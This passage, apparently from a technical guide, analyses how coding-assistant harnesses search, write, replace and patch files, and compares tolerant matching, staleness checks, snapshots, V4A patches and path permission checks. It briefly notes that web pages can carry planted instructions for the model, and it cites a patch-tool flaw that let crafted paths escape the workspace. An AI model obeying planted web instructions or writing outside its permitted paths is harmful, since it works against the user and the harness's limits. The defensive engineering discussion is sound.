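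The two methods also fail on different queries. For one change to the pandas library, the developer's title contained "DOC" and "docs", and BM25 ranked a documentation file first and the right file eighth. The embedding model ranked the right file first. When a language model rewrote the description using the code's terms, BM25 ranked the right file first and the embedding model ranked it seventh. Xue and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which method would do better, but a fixed combination of the two rankings did better than either alone.

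Other studies also had mixed results. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), small models trained with an embedding tool found the right files more accurately than those trained with grep, but one grep-trained model was better at finding the right class or function on SWE-bench Lite. In *Better Call Grep* (2026), a study of code completion, a model wrote ripgrep commands that found exact matches semantic methods often missed, and each search took under 0.02 seconds.

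The model doing the searching may matter more than the search method. In *CodeGrep* (2026), BM25 and an embedding model each produced high-quality results on 7.0% of tasks, while a model trained to search did so on 43.0%. The trained model's developers ran this test on their own evaluation set. Xue and colleagues also concluded that the choice of language model mattered more than the search tool, based on a test of 96 tasks in which assistants could call grep directly.

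There is less evidence for syntax-aware search. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that a language-server tool improved two open models' understanding of repositories. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) describes the token savings that developers often claim for such tools as "asserted, not measured". Models may also ignore the tool. In a 20-task pilot for *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), an assistant with an optional tool for tracing which functions call which mostly used grep instead. The same study found that grep-based assistants sometimes stopped at a function call and never reached the implementation. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) recommends explicitly telling the model to use the language server for definitions and references, and grep for broad searches.

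Pattern search is a reasonable default for an assistant that edits files, since it needs no index and always searches the current version. Embeddings are most worth adding when many people ask questions about the same large repository in words that do not appear in the code.

### Web search is a different permission

A web search tool looks much like a file search tool to the model, since both take a query and return matching text. OpenDev, the assistant Bui describes, handles file operations and web access in separate parts of its code, which is sensible because the two kinds of search carry different risks.

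Anyone who can publish a web page can try to plant instructions in it. Hermes marks web results as untrusted before the model receives them. A workspace can also contain text from strangers, but the user has at least some control over what goes into it.

A web search also sends the query to another company. If the model looks up an error message from `logs/app.log`, the query may include a customer's name or an internal address. Ripgrep runs on the user's machine and sends nothing out itself, but the harness passes its results to the model, which often runs on a vendor's servers. Embedding search can send text to another company if an outside service computes the vectors. OpenClaw's conversation search uses OpenAI for this by default, and a code index built the same way would send out the source code.

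## Writing files and replacing exact text

The simplest tool for writing a file takes a path and the complete new contents, which the harness saves. This works well for new files, but to change one line of an existing file, the model has to write out all the other lines again. For a 400-line billing.py, that is about 4,000 tokens of output, while an exact string replacement would take a few dozen.

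### Writing whole files

Writing whole files has two risks. The first is accidentally overwriting an existing file. Suppose the user asks for tests of `invoice()`, and the model writes them to `tests/test_billing.py` without listing the folder first. If that file already exists, a tool that doesn't check for it replaces the old tests with the new ones and reports success.

The second risk is that the model deliberately rewrites a file but leaves something out. It might omit `quote()`, or write a comment such as `# rest of the file unchanged` instead of the code. The harness saves exactly what it receives, so the comment replaces the code in the file. A truncated read can cause the same loss. OpenDev's reading tool cuts any result over 30,000 characters to the first and last 10,000, with a marker in between. A model that rewrote the file from this result could not reproduce the middle.

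Bui calls accidental overwrites a common failure when models reconstruct files from memory, but gives no count. OpenDev's writing tool therefore only creates new files. If the path exists, the tool returns an error that directs the model to the editing tool. Mistral Vibe adopted the same rule between April and July 2026, according to Barbaste and colleagues. Hermes, by contrast, steers the model towards writing the whole file after three failed edits. This can end a series of failures, but the model must then reproduce the full file accurately after misquoting parts of it three times.

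A create-only tool should check for the file and create it in a single operation, as Python does when a program opens a file in mode `"x"`. Otherwise, another program could create the file between the check and the write. The ban on overwriting applies only to this tool, so a model with a shell can still overwrite any file the shell can write to.

### Replacing text that occurs exactly once

Exact string replacement avoids both risks by leaving the rest of the file alone. The whole algorithm fits in a few lines of Python, and the sample code that Anthropic gives developers works the same way:

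```python
def replace_text(path, old_text, new_text):
    content = read(path)
    matches = content.count(old_text)
    if matches == 0:
        return "No change made. old_text does not occur in the file."
    if matches > 1:
        return f"No change made. old_text occurs {matches} times."
    save(path, content.replace(old_text, new_text))
    return "Replaced the text at one location."
```

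The harness reads the file afresh, counts the matches and saves only if there is exactly one. In billing.py, the result depends on what the model quotes:

| Old text | Matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `rate = 0.20` | 2 | Error |
| `rate = 0.20\n    return amount * (1 + rate)` | 2 | Error |
| `def invoice(amount):\n    rate = 0.20` | 1 | Edit in `invoice()` |
| `def invoice(amount):\n  rate = 0.20` | 0 | Error |

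The second attempt fails because the two functions have the same last line. A longer quotation helps only if it includes text that differs, which here is the line with the function's name. The last attempt is indented two spaces where the file has four.

Text that matches only once can still match in the wrong place. If an edit was meant for `invoice()`, which had the rate as `0.2`, but `quote()` had it as `0.20`, the text `rate = 0.20` would match only in `quote()`. The harness would change the wrong function and confirm the edit. Including the function line in the text to be replaced is therefore a good habit, even when a shorter text would be unique.

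Some tools can make more than one replacement per call. Mistral Vibe's `replace_all` option changes every match, which is useful for renaming a variable but would change both rates in billing.py. Pi accepts several replacements at once and rejects the call if any of them overlap.

The short algorithm also has a few problems that are easy to miss. Python's `count` ignores overlapping matches, so if a file has three identical lines in a row and the model quotes two of them, the quotation fits in two places, but `count` returns 1 and the tool changes the first pair. Windows files usually end each line with two characters, and Linux files with one. Anthropic's sample code opens files in Python's text mode, which converts Windows endings to Linux ones on reading. If the code runs on Linux, it saves the file with the Linux endings, so an edit to one line of a Windows file changes every line.

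The sample code also empties the file before writing the new contents, so a crash before it finishes would leave the file incomplete. It is safer to write a temporary file and then rename it over the original, as OpenDev does with its own session records. On Linux and macOS, the rename leaves either the complete old version or the complete new one.

After a successful edit, the tool can return code errors along with the confirmation. OpenDev notifies the language server of the change, waits up to three seconds and adds up to 20 errors to the result. It leaves out warnings to save context. OpenCode also adds language-server findings to its edit results. SWE-agent's syntax check discarded a broken edit, whereas OpenDev keeps the edit and lets the model fix it.

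### The four commands of Anthropic's editor

Anthropic's editing tool combines reading, writing and replacement in one definition. Each call contains a command, a path and the arguments for that command:

| Command | Other arguments | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `view` | `view_range` (optional) | Returns a file or part of it, or lists a folder |
| `create` | `file_text` | Creates a file with this text |
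| `str_replace` | `old_str`, `new_str` | Replaces text that occurs exactly once |
| `insert` | `insert_line`, `insert_text` | Adds text after the given line, or at the top if the line is 0 |

There is no command for deleting or renaming a file. To remove a passage, the model can replace it with an empty string.

Anthropic does not specify what `create` should do when the file already exists, so one developer's version may return an error while another's may overwrite the file. Developers cannot change the tool's schema, so a tool result may be the model's only indication of which version it has.

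`insert` is the least protected of the editing commands because it uses a line number to locate the edit. To add a comment above `invoice()`, the model would insert it after line 4, the blank line between the functions. If the user has added a line at the top of the file since the model viewed it, line 4 is now the last line of `quote()`, and the comment ends up directly below it. The harness has no quoted text to compare with the file, so it returns no error. Each insertion also shifts the line numbers below it, so when a model plans several from a single view, later ones can land in the wrong place. Working from the bottom of the file up avoids this problem, and OpenDev's renaming tool applies its changes in that order.

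### Tolerant matching

Models often misquote the old text slightly. They drop a trailing space, change the indentation or write `\n` where the file has an actual line break. An exact tool returns an error, and the model must reread the file and try again. Tolerant matching accepts some of these differences. OpenDev first tried an exact match and then one that ignored surrounding whitespace, but Bui reports that this version was the largest source of "content not found" errors. The current version tries nine steps in order and stops at the first that succeeds:

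| Step | What counts as a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | The exact text |
| 2 | The same lines, ignoring spaces at the ends of lines |
| 3 | The same first and last lines, with the middle scored for similarity (threshold 0.3 if there are several candidates) |
| 4 | The same text after reducing every run of whitespace to one space |
| 5 | The same lines, ignoring indentation and blank lines |
| 6 | The same text after converting codes such as `\n` and `\t` into the characters they stand for |
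| 7 | The text without whitespace at its start and end, extended to whole lines if necessary |
| 8 | The same first and last non-empty lines, with at least 0.5 similarity |
| 9 | The same trimmed lines, checked across all occurrences |

Each step returns the matching passage as it appears in the file, and the tool replaces it. The tool still returns an error if more than one passage matches. Steps 2 and 4 mostly ignore differences that do not affect the code. Steps 3 and 8 are much riskier because they can accept a passage whose middle differs from what the model quoted. Step 5 is risky in Python, where indentation determines which lines belong to a loop or condition.

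Suppose that billing.py has grown a little:

```python
def quote(amount):
    rate = 0.20
    total = amount * (1 + rate)
    return total

def invoice(amount):
    rate = 0.2
    total = amount * (1 + rate)
    total = round(total, 2)
    return total
```

The model wants to change `invoice()`, but it writes the rate as `0.20` in the old text:

```python
    rate = 0.20
    total = amount * (1 + rate)
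    total = round(total, 2)
    return total
```

This text does not occur in the file, so a tool that requires an exact match would return an error. Step 2 also fails. Step 3 looks for a passage that starts with `rate = 0.20` and ends with `return total`, and the body of `quote()` does both. The middle of that passage has one line where the model's text has two, but the similarity is about 0.69, above 0.3. Under the rules Bui describes, the tool would replace the body of `quote()` with the new text. Customers would then get quotes at 21% and invoices at 20%, and the model would receive a confirmation.

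The uniqueness check does not help here, because `quote()` is the only candidate. If the tool reported that the match was approximate and returned the changed lines with the function name above them, the model could notice the mistake and correct it.

Barbaste and colleagues found tolerant matching in several other assistants, with different limits. OpenCode also has nine steps, but it requires a similarity of 0.65 and rejects matches of a disproportionate size. Hermes uses thresholds between 0.50 and 0.80. The programs may calculate similarity differently, so their thresholds are not directly comparable. Aider converts absolute indentation into changes from one line to the next, which lets it match a block that the model quoted with the wrong overall indentation.

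Pi is the most cautious of the tolerant tools. It ignores differences in trailing whitespace and between equivalent characters, such as curly and straight quotation marks, but has no similarity threshold. It also keeps the original whitespace on lines that the edit does not change. In the example, Pi would return an error because none of its rules treat `0.2` and `0.20` as the same text.

Gemini CLI goes furthest in tolerating inexact edits. If exact, whitespace-tolerant, pattern-based and approximate matching all fail, the harness makes a separate model call to repair the edit. That call includes the failed old and new text and an instruction from the main model about what the edit should achieve. The instruction provides useful information that a similarity score lacks. For example, given "raise the rate in `invoice()`", a model would probably choose the right function. But the repair is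 still a guess, and it requires another model call.

Tolerant matching clearly prevents some failed edits, but there is little evidence of how many it prevents or how often it changes the wrong place. Bui writes that the nine steps resolved "the vast majority of edit failures" but gives no figures. The popularity of tolerant matching is also weak evidence, because the developers borrowed from one another. Comments in OpenCode's code credit Gemini CLI and Cline, another assistant, while comments in Hermes credit OpenCode.

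Barbaste and colleagues see the opposite trend at Mistral Vibe, which replaced its old editing tool with exact replacement between April and July 2026. They take this as evidence that strict tools suit stronger models. But they also found, on re-examination, that the old tool's approximate matcher had only suggested the closest text in error messages and had never applied an approximate edit. The change is therefore weak evidence about whether tolerating inexact matches is still worthwhile.

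For most tools, the safest compromise is to ignore invisible differences and return an error with the closest matching text for any other mismatch. This requires another call when the model misquotes something, but it lets the model check whether the suggested passage is the intended one. OpenDev's tool accepts looser matches than its instructions to the model, which require the old text to match exactly. The stricter instructions at least discourage careless quotation.

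### Stale, simultaneous and cut-off edits

An edit is stale if the file has changed since the model read it. With whole-file writing, a stale edit can erase someone else's work. If the user corrects a line in `quote()` while the model is rewriting the file from its earlier copy, the correction disappears when the harness saves the model's version.

Exact replacement is safer than writing the whole file because the harness matches the old text against the current file. Corrections elsewhere in the file survive, and the match fails if the quoted passage has changed. A successful edit can still be wrong. If the user has just changed `invoice()` so that code two lines below the quoted line reads the rate from a settings file, the model's edit to the old line may succeed but have no effect on the invoices.

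One protection is to require the model to read a file before editing it. A harness can enforce this in code or merely ask for it in the model's instructions. OpenCode's tool description says the rule is enforced, but as noted earlier, Barbaste and colleagues found no code that enforces it. The description could still be useful, since it may well lead the model to read the file first. But it gives no protection when the model ignores it, and a developer who relied on it would be wrong about what the tool prevents.

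A read requirement alone does not detect later changes. To detect them, the harness can store a hash of the file, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, and compare it with a new one before saving. Comparing modification times takes less computation but is less exact, because saving a file without changing it updates the time. OpenDev records when the model last read each file. It rejects an edit if the file's modification time is more than 50 milliseconds after that read, and instructs the model to read the file again. The margin allows for imprecise file system clocks.

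OpenDev records when the model reads a file but, as Bui describes it, not which lines the model received. A view of the first 100 lines would therefore count as a read of the whole file. A read from much earlier in the session would also count, even if the harness has since removed the text from the conversation to save space.

Simultaneous edits can also overwrite each other. Suppose one call raises the rate in `invoice()` while another adds a comment to `quote()` in the same file. Both read the original file. The first saves the new rate, and then the second saves its own version, which has the comment and the old rate. Both calls return a confirmation, even though the file no longer contains the new rate.

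The usual solution is to run edits to the same file one at a time. OpenDev uses a lock for each path. Pi keeps a queue for each file and looks up the file's real location first, so two names for the same file share a queue. Gemini CLI runs all file edits in sequence, which is simpler and a little slower. These measures cover only the assistant's own editing tools. The user's text editor does not wait for OpenDev's lock, so it can still change the file in the short time between the assistant's last check and its save.

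An edit cut off by the length limit can also pass the match count. If the reply ends partway through the new text for `invoice()` and the harness repairs the call, the old text is still complete and matches once, so the harness saves an incomplete function. If only the `return` line is missing, the file would even pass a syntax check, but `invoice()` would return nothing. Pi prevents this by refusing to run any call from a reply that hit the limit, as described earlier.

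### When the user edits the same code

Users often change files during a session. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of the real coding sessions it analysed. It also introduces SWE-Touch, a benchmark that tests how models respond when such a change conflicts with the task.

Three models first attempted each task, and the researchers identified code that the attempts had in common. A separate coding assistant wrote a small, plausible edit near that code, averaging seven changed lines. The edit had to fail the task's tests on its own and also make the known correct solution fail when the two were combined. During the benchmark, software applied the edit when the model read or changed the affected code, up to three times, each time with a message that presented the change as the user's.

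Nine models worked on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three runs in each condition. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| Model | Alone | With conflicting edits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | −1.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | −13.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | −9.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | −4.8 |
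| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 | −11.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | −4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | −16.5 |

The average loss was 7.7 points, but models with similar scores when working alone could lose very different amounts, as MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max did. The interruption itself does not seem to have caused the loss. When Tan and colleagues gave seven of the models small edits that helped with the task without solving it, scores changed by an average of only −0.1 points, whereas the same seven models lost 7.2 points with conflicting edits.

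In 63.3% of runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved alone, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the conflicting code in only 17.2% of its failures, and more often replaced it with something that was also wrong.

Tan and colleagues interpret the results as limited awareness of a changing workspace. Another possible explanation is that a model has some reason to keep code that the user has just claimed as their own. In ordinary use, asking the user might be the best response, but the benchmark scored only the final tests. Deference to the message cannot fully explain the results, because in a smaller comparison with four models, edits made without any message still lowered scores by 1.0 to 9.5 points.

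The edits were simulated and deliberately wrong, so the losses do not measure how much ordinary collaboration suffers. The models also worked only through a shell, without an editing tool that could reject stale edits. With such a check, a model would learn that the file had changed, but not whether the user's version was right. The messages in SWE-Touch gave a similar warning but did not consistently help in the four-model comparison. Staleness checks are still worth having to prevent lost work, but models also need to compare the new code with the task and test the result.

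### Undo and snapshots

Anthropic removed the `undo_edit` command from its editor in April 2025, though OpenHands still has one in its version of the tool. Anthropic now advises developers to back up files before editing, and its sample code copies `billing.py` to `billing.py.backup`. Each new backup overwrites the last, so after two edits the original is gone, which numbered copies would prevent.

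OpenDev logs every file that its tools create, change or delete, along with the earlier contents. An undo command reverses the latest entry. The list in memory holds 50 operations and drops the oldest first. The log misses changes made by shell commands. For example, if the model installs a package, the installer may rewrite other files in the project.

Snapshots cover more of these changes. OpenDev keeps a second git repository outside the project, separate from the user's history, and records the project directory there at each step that modifies files. To undo a step, it compares the current files with the snapshot and restores the ones that differ. OpenCode has a similar repository and can return both the files and the conversation to an earlier point. Mistral Vibe creates a checkpoint for each user message and makes restoring the files optional. Pi lets users go back to an earlier point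 in the conversation but leaves the files as they are. The model then continues from a conversation in which `invoice()` still has the old rate, while the file on disk has the new one.

OpenDev's snapshots leave out anything outside the project directory and any files the project's `.gitignore` excludes. If a shell command damages `settings.local`, which the example project ignores, the snapshot has no copy to restore. Restoring can also destroy the user's work, because OpenDev restores whole files. If the user has corrected `quote()` since the snapshot, undoing the model's change to `invoice()` would remove the correction too. Showing the user the differences before restoring would reduce this risk.

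No snapshot can reverse effects outside the file system. If the assistant has changed the rate, run the billing program and e-mailed the invoices, undo can restore 0.20 in billing.py, but the customers still have invoices at 21%.

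## Applying patches

A call to `replace_text` changes one place in one file, so renaming a function that ten files use takes at least ten calls. With a patch, the model can write all the changes as one text, and the harness applies them together. Programmers exchanged patches long before language models existed, usually as unified diffs, the format that git prints.

### One change in two formats

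As a unified diff, the change to `invoice()` looks like this:

```diff
--- a/billing.py
+++ b/billing.py
@@ -3,5 +3,5 @@
     return amount * (1 + rate)
 
 def invoice(amount):
-    rate = 0.20
+    rate = 0.21
     return amount * (1 + rate)
```

The first two lines name the file before and after the change, with git's prefixes `a/` and `b/`. The third line is the header of a hunk, a single contiguous change. Its `-3,5` means the hunk covers five lines of the old file, starting at line 3, and `+3,5` means the same for the new file. In the rest of the hunk, a minus sign marks a line to remove, a plus sign marks a line to add, and a space marks context, which stays unchanged. The blank line between the functions is also context, so it consists of a single space.

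People rarely write the header by hand, because diff programs count the lines for them. A model that writes a diff directly has to give the hunk's line counts in the header before it writes those lines. The starting line in the new file also depends on how many lines the earlier hunks add or remove. For example, if the earlier hunks add two lines in total, a seven-line hunk that starts at line 250 of the old file and changes one line needs the header `@@ -250,7 +252,7 @@`.

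A wrong starting line often does no harm, because the standard program `patch` uses it as a first guess and then searches nearby for the context. A wrong count is worse, because `patch` uses the counts to determine where the hunk ends and will usually reject the patch as malformed. The source code of *kwaak 0.16.0*, a coding assistant, contains a function, with the comment "llms are dumb and cannot count" above it, that repairs the headers by searching near the stated position.

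OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* describes V4A, a format without line numbers or counts:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: billing.py
@@ def invoice(amount):
-    rate = 0.20
+    rate = 0.21
     return amount * (1 + rate)
*** End Patch
```

The first and last lines mark where the patch begins and ends. The second line gives the operation and the path. The text after `@@` is an anchor, and the harness looks for the hunk after the line of the file that matches it. The next three lines work as in a unified diff, with a minus sign for a removed line, a plus sign for an added line and a space for context. Other lines can add a file (`*** Add File:`), delete one (`*** Delete File:`) or, directly below an update line, rename it (`*** Move to:`).

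The model can copy everything it needs to locate a change directly from the file it has read. By default, OpenAI asks for three lines of context above and below each change, and an anchor only when those lines don't identify the place. In billing.py, three lines above the rate would have included `def invoice(amount):`, so the patch could have omitted the anchor.

### Locating each hunk

For a patch that only updates files, the algorithm is short. Here `old_lines` contains a hunk's context and removed lines, and `new_lines` contains its context and added lines:

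```python
def apply_patch(patch_text):
    sections = parse(patch_text)      # one section per file
    check_paths(sections)             # resolve and check every path
    results = {}
    for section in sections:
        lines = read_lines(section.path)
        new_text, position = [], 0
        for hunk in section.hunks:
            start = find(lines, hunk.anchor, hunk.old_lines, position)
            if start is None:
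                return f"No change made. Context not found in {section.path}."
            new_text += lines[position:start] + hunk.new_lines
            position = start + len(hunk.old_lines)
        results[section.path] = new_text + lines[position:]
    write_all(results)
    return "Patch applied."
```

The harness finds where a hunk applies by searching for text that includes the lines to be removed, so a match also confirms that those lines are in the file. In the example, it searches below `def invoice(amount):` and finds the two old lines at lines 6 and 7. It then copies lines 1 to 5, adds the hunk's new lines and saves the file.

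OpenAI published a program that applies V4A patches, which it had also used in training GPT-4.1. The program looks for each hunk in up to three passes. It first requires an exact match, then ignores whitespace at the ends of lines, and finally ignores it at their beginnings too. No pass ignores spaces inside a line, so an example in OpenAI's documentation for its patch tool would fail in this program, because the file contains `fib(n - 1)` and the line to be removed has `fib(n-1)`.

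Unlike exact string replacement, the program does not require a match to be unique. It takes the first one after the previous hunk. It also ignores an anchor that it cannot find and searches from where it was. Both rules matter in billing.py, where the two functions contain the same lines:

| Mistake in the patch for `invoice()` | Result in OpenAI's published program |
|---|---|
| None | Edit in `invoice()` |
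| No anchor | Edit in `quote()` |
| Anchor misspelt as `def invoices(amount):` | Edit in `quote()` |
| Anchor shortened to `def invoice` | Edit in `quote()` |
| Old rate misquoted as `0.2` | Error, no change |
| Old and new rate indented by two spaces | Edit in `invoice()`, but Python can no longer run the file |

In all but one of these cases, the program prints "Done!". It scores how loosely the hunks matched but discards the score, so the model receives no warning. Codex's own program, written in Rust, is stricter and returns an error if the anchor is missing.

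The shortened anchor fails because the program compares it with whole lines. OpenAI's instructions to the model give the example `@@ class BaseClass`, which lacks the colon that would end the line in Python, so the program would ignore that anchor too. The instructions also recommend stacking two anchors, one for the class and one for the method, when the same code occurs many times. But the published parser returns the error "Nothing in this section" when one `@@` line directly follows another. *The V4A Diff Format*, a blog article about Codex, reports that engineers at Warp, which makes a terminal program, found a related fault in Codex's parser. A developer who adopts the format should test the instructions and the parser together.

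Hunks must also be in the same order as the code they change. Suppose `quote()` comes before `invoice()` in the file, but a patch raises the rate in `invoice()` first and in `quote()` second. The published program never searches backwards, so the second hunk fails and neither function changes. If a third function further down had the same rate line, the hunk meant for `quote()` could change that function instead.

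A hunk with only added lines is ambiguous in another way. If the model places a comment below the anchor `def invoice(amount):` without context lines, OpenAI's published program inserts it directly below the anchor, while Codex's program adds it at the end of the file. Requiring at least one line of context would avoid this ambiguity.

### One text or separate operations

OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* demonstrates the two ways the model can deliver a V4A patch. In Codex, the patch is a single free-form text containing all the paths and changes, as in the example above. The model does not wrap it in JSON, so it can write line breaks and quotation marks without escaping them.

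With the ready-made `apply_patch` tool in OpenAI's developer interface, the harness receives a separate object for each file:

```json
{"type": "apply_patch_call", "call_id": "call_3",
 "operation": {
  "type": "update_file",
  "path": "billing.py",
  "diff": "@@ def invoice(amount):\n-    rate = 0.20\n+    rate = 0.21\n     return amount * (1 + rate)\n"}}
```

The operation's type is `create_file`, `update_file` or `delete_file`. The first two include a diff, and a deletion needs only the path. The harness reports each operation as completed or failed, with an optional message. OpenAI lists no operation for renaming, so the model has to write out the file's whole contents under the new name and delete the old file.

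The model itself might not write the separate objects. *Responses API Patches function*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces what its writer says is the tool definition the model receives. The definition specifies a single free-form text with the usual begin and end lines, and its grammar has no line for renaming. If this is accurate, OpenAI's servers parse the text and split it into operations before the harness receives them. The writer recommends using "Add File" and "Update File" in prompts because those are the terms in the model's instructions.

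Separate operations leave less work for the developer. The harness can check `path` against its rules before processing the diff, and the diff cannot redirect the change to another file. In OpenAI's sample code, the function that processes the diff receives only the old text and returns the new text. The free-text format is more compact for changes to many files and allows renaming, but the developer's code must parse it correctly to determine which files it affects.

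### Constraining a patch with a grammar

Constrained decoding, which blocks any token that could not continue a valid call, also works for patches. The developer supplies a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are valid. OpenAI's is written for Lark, a parsing library for Python. Shortened and with simpler names, its main rules are:

```
patch:   "*** Begin Patch"  file+  "*** End Patch"
file:    add | delete | update
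update:  "*** Update File: " path  rename?  line*
line:    "@@" anchor?  |  (" " | "-" | "+") text
```

A plus sign after a name means one or more, an asterisk means any number, and a question mark means at most one. After the opening line, the model can only begin an add, delete or update line. Once it has given the path of a file to update, each following line must begin with `@@`, a space, a minus sign, a plus sign or one of the `***` markers. The model cannot omit the end line or put an explanation between two hunks.

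Like a schema, the grammar checks only form, so the model can still write a patch that misquotes the existing code. The grammar also permits the stacked anchors that OpenAI's published parser rejects. It can also accept a line with no prefix if the line is indented, because the first space of the indentation counts as the prefix. This is harmless for a context line, because the looser matching passes can still match it.

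A grammar of this kind would help less with unified diffs. It could ensure that the header contains four numbers, but not that the second equals the number of old lines that follow. V4A suits constrained decoding better because its form does not depend on counting. The next section reports measured failure rates for each format.

### When the second of three files fails

Suppose that the user wants `invoice()` renamed to `make_invoice()`, and the model sends a patch for the three files that contain the name:

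```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: billing.py
@@
-def invoice(amount):
+def make_invoice(amount):
*** Update File: reports.py
@@
-total = billing.invoice(amount)
+total = billing.make_invoice(amount)
*** Update File: tests/test_billing.py
@@
-assert billing.invoice(100) == 121
+assert billing.make_invoice(100) == 121
*** End Patch
```

In the meantime, the user has changed the line in reports.py to `total = billing.invoice(net)`, so the second file no longer contains the text to be removed. The result depends on how the harness applies the patch:

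| Method | billing.py | reports.py | tests/test_billing.py |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first failure | New name | Old name | Old name |
| Continue and report each file | New name | Old name | New name |
| All or nothing | Old name | Old name | Old name |

With either of the first two methods, reports.py now calls a function that does not exist. With all-or-nothing (atomic) application, the program still works, and the model can reread reports.py and send the patch again.

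File-by-file application saves tokens, because the model only has to repeat the part that failed. It depends on an exact report, though. If the harness returned only "Patch failed", the model might send the whole patch again, and this time billing.py would fail because its old text is gone. Kwaak changes nothing if any hunk fails, yet its error message still asks the model whether the changes "have not been applied already". A useful report for the example would be:

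```
Updated: billing.py, tests/test_billing.py
Not changed: reports.py (line to remove not found:
  "total = billing.invoice(amount)")
```

OpenAI lets developers choose between all-or-nothing application and file-by-file reporting. All-or-nothing seems the better default for a rename, where the files depend on one another, while file-by-file reporting is fine for corrections to ten unrelated documents. To apply separate operations all-or-nothing, the harness must collect every operation in the reply and work out all the new texts before saving any. OpenAI's sample code applies and reports the operations one at a time.

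OpenAI's published program for the free-text format computes the new contents of every file before it writes any of them, so a mismatch in reports.py leaves all three files unchanged. But if a write fails after the program has saved billing.py, for example because the disk is full, the other two files keep the old name and the program does not restore billing.py. Codex's program computes and saves each file in turn during its writing step, so a mismatch found at that point can also leave earlier files changed.

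Temporary files reduce this risk too, provided the harness writes all of them before renaming any. Most failures would then occur before any original file changes. A crash between two renames could still leave some files patched and others not, but the harness could then restore the originals from a snapshot.

Whatever the method, the model has to know whether the patch succeeded. For its tests on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI told GPT-4.1 that the tool would always end its output with "Done!", even if the patch had failed, and that any errors would appear above that line. Output that began with the patch's status would be less likely to mislead the model.

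### Finding every path in a patch

A permission check for `replace_text` has one path to examine. A free-text patch can affect many files, including some that do not appear on an update line:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: billing.py
*** Move to: archive/billing.py
@@ def invoice(amount):
-    rate = 0.20
+    rate = 0.21
*** Delete File: tests/test_billing.py
*** Add File: settings.local
+rate = 0.21
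*** End Patch
```

If the harness checked only the first path, this would look like a small edit to billing.py. OpenAI's published program would do much more:

| Path | Effect |
|---|---|
| `billing.py` | Read, then deleted |
| `archive/billing.py` | Overwritten with the changed text |
| `tests/test_billing.py` | Deleted |
| `settings.local` | Created, or overwritten if it exists |

In the last row, an existing `settings.local` would lose its contents, even though the program contains an error message for adding a file that already exists. The program compares the new path only with the files it has loaded, and it loads only the ones the patch updates or deletes. The sample code for OpenAI's ready-made tool avoids this by opening new files in a mode that fails if the file exists.

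Renames are also easy to overlook. The published program has one function that lists the paths to update or delete and another that lists the paths to add, but neither returns the destination of a `*** Move to:` line. A permission check built from these two functions would miss a move to `archive/billing.py`, even if the user had forbidden changes to that folder. A rename needs permission to write at the destination and to delete at the source. If the source and destination are the same, a rename also destroys the file, because the program saves the new text and then deletes the file it has just saved.

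OpenClaw handles this last case by updating the file in place. To replace an existing file by adding or moving another one there, a patch must first delete the old file. OpenClaw also applies different rules to symbolic links, which are entries that point to another location. An update can pass through a linked folder if the target stays inside the workspace, but adding a file there fails. Deleting a link removes only the link.

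It is safest to get the paths from the parser that will apply the patch. A separate text search can miss paths the parser accepts, especially since the format has variants. For example, *V4A Patch Format Parser*, a file from the Hermes assistant, accepts `*** Move File: old/path.py -> new/path.py`, with both paths on one line. A search written for OpenAI's version would find neither path.

The harness should check the complete list of paths before it writes anything. If it checked each path just before saving that file, a patch with a forbidden third path would change two files before the harness rejected it. Checking before reading is better still, because the published program opens every file to be updated or deleted before it finishes parsing the patch. An approval prompt should show the same list, with deletions and renames marked, because a user who sees only the first few lines of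 a long patch may miss a deletion near the end.

The harness must make these checks even when the model has been told which paths to use. OpenAI tells models to use only relative paths, but the published program also accepts absolute ones, and the sample patch in the *Codex Prompting Guide* changes `/app/page.tsx`. After collecting the paths, the harness must also determine where each one leads. GCVE's *GHSA-r5fq-947m-xm57* (2026) records a flaw that let crafted paths in OpenClaw's patch tool reach files outside the workspace. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-32007* (2026), versions before 2026.2.23 enforced the workspace limit inconsistently for folders mounted from elsewhere.

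## Which edit formats models handle best

The new rate in `invoice()` can reach the disk as a fresh copy of billing.py, an exact string replacement or a patch. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) define an edit format as a pair of functions. Diff compares the old code C with the new code C′ and produces a description of the change, and Patch applies a description to the old code. For any C and C′, the two must satisfy:

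```
Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′
```

The description must therefore contain everything Patch needs to rebuild the new code from the old. The simplest case is a whole-file rewrite, where Diff returns C′ itself and Patch doesn't use the old code.

Search/replace blocks, which Aider made popular, do not quite meet this condition. They are a plain-text form of string replacement in which marker lines separate the old text from the new. If the file itself contains a marker line, the harness may split the edit in the wrong place. A JSON tool call avoids this problem because it puts the old and new text in separate fields.

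The condition applies only to descriptions that Diff computes by comparing C with a finished C′. A model has no finished C′, so it writes the description directly and can make mistakes.

### What an edit costs in tokens

Suppose that the model changes one line in the 400-line version of billing.py, at 10 tokens a line, and quotes three lines of context on each side:

| Format | Lines the model writes | Tokens |
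|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 400 | 4,000 |
| Exact string replacement | 7 old and 7 new | 140 |
| Context patch | 6 context, 1 removed, 1 added | 80 |

A rewrite becomes shorter than string replacement at about 29 separate changes (29 × 140 = 4,060) and is the same length as a patch at 50. These figures leave out paths, markers and JSON, which add a little to every edit. Changes close together can share context lines, which raises both thresholds.

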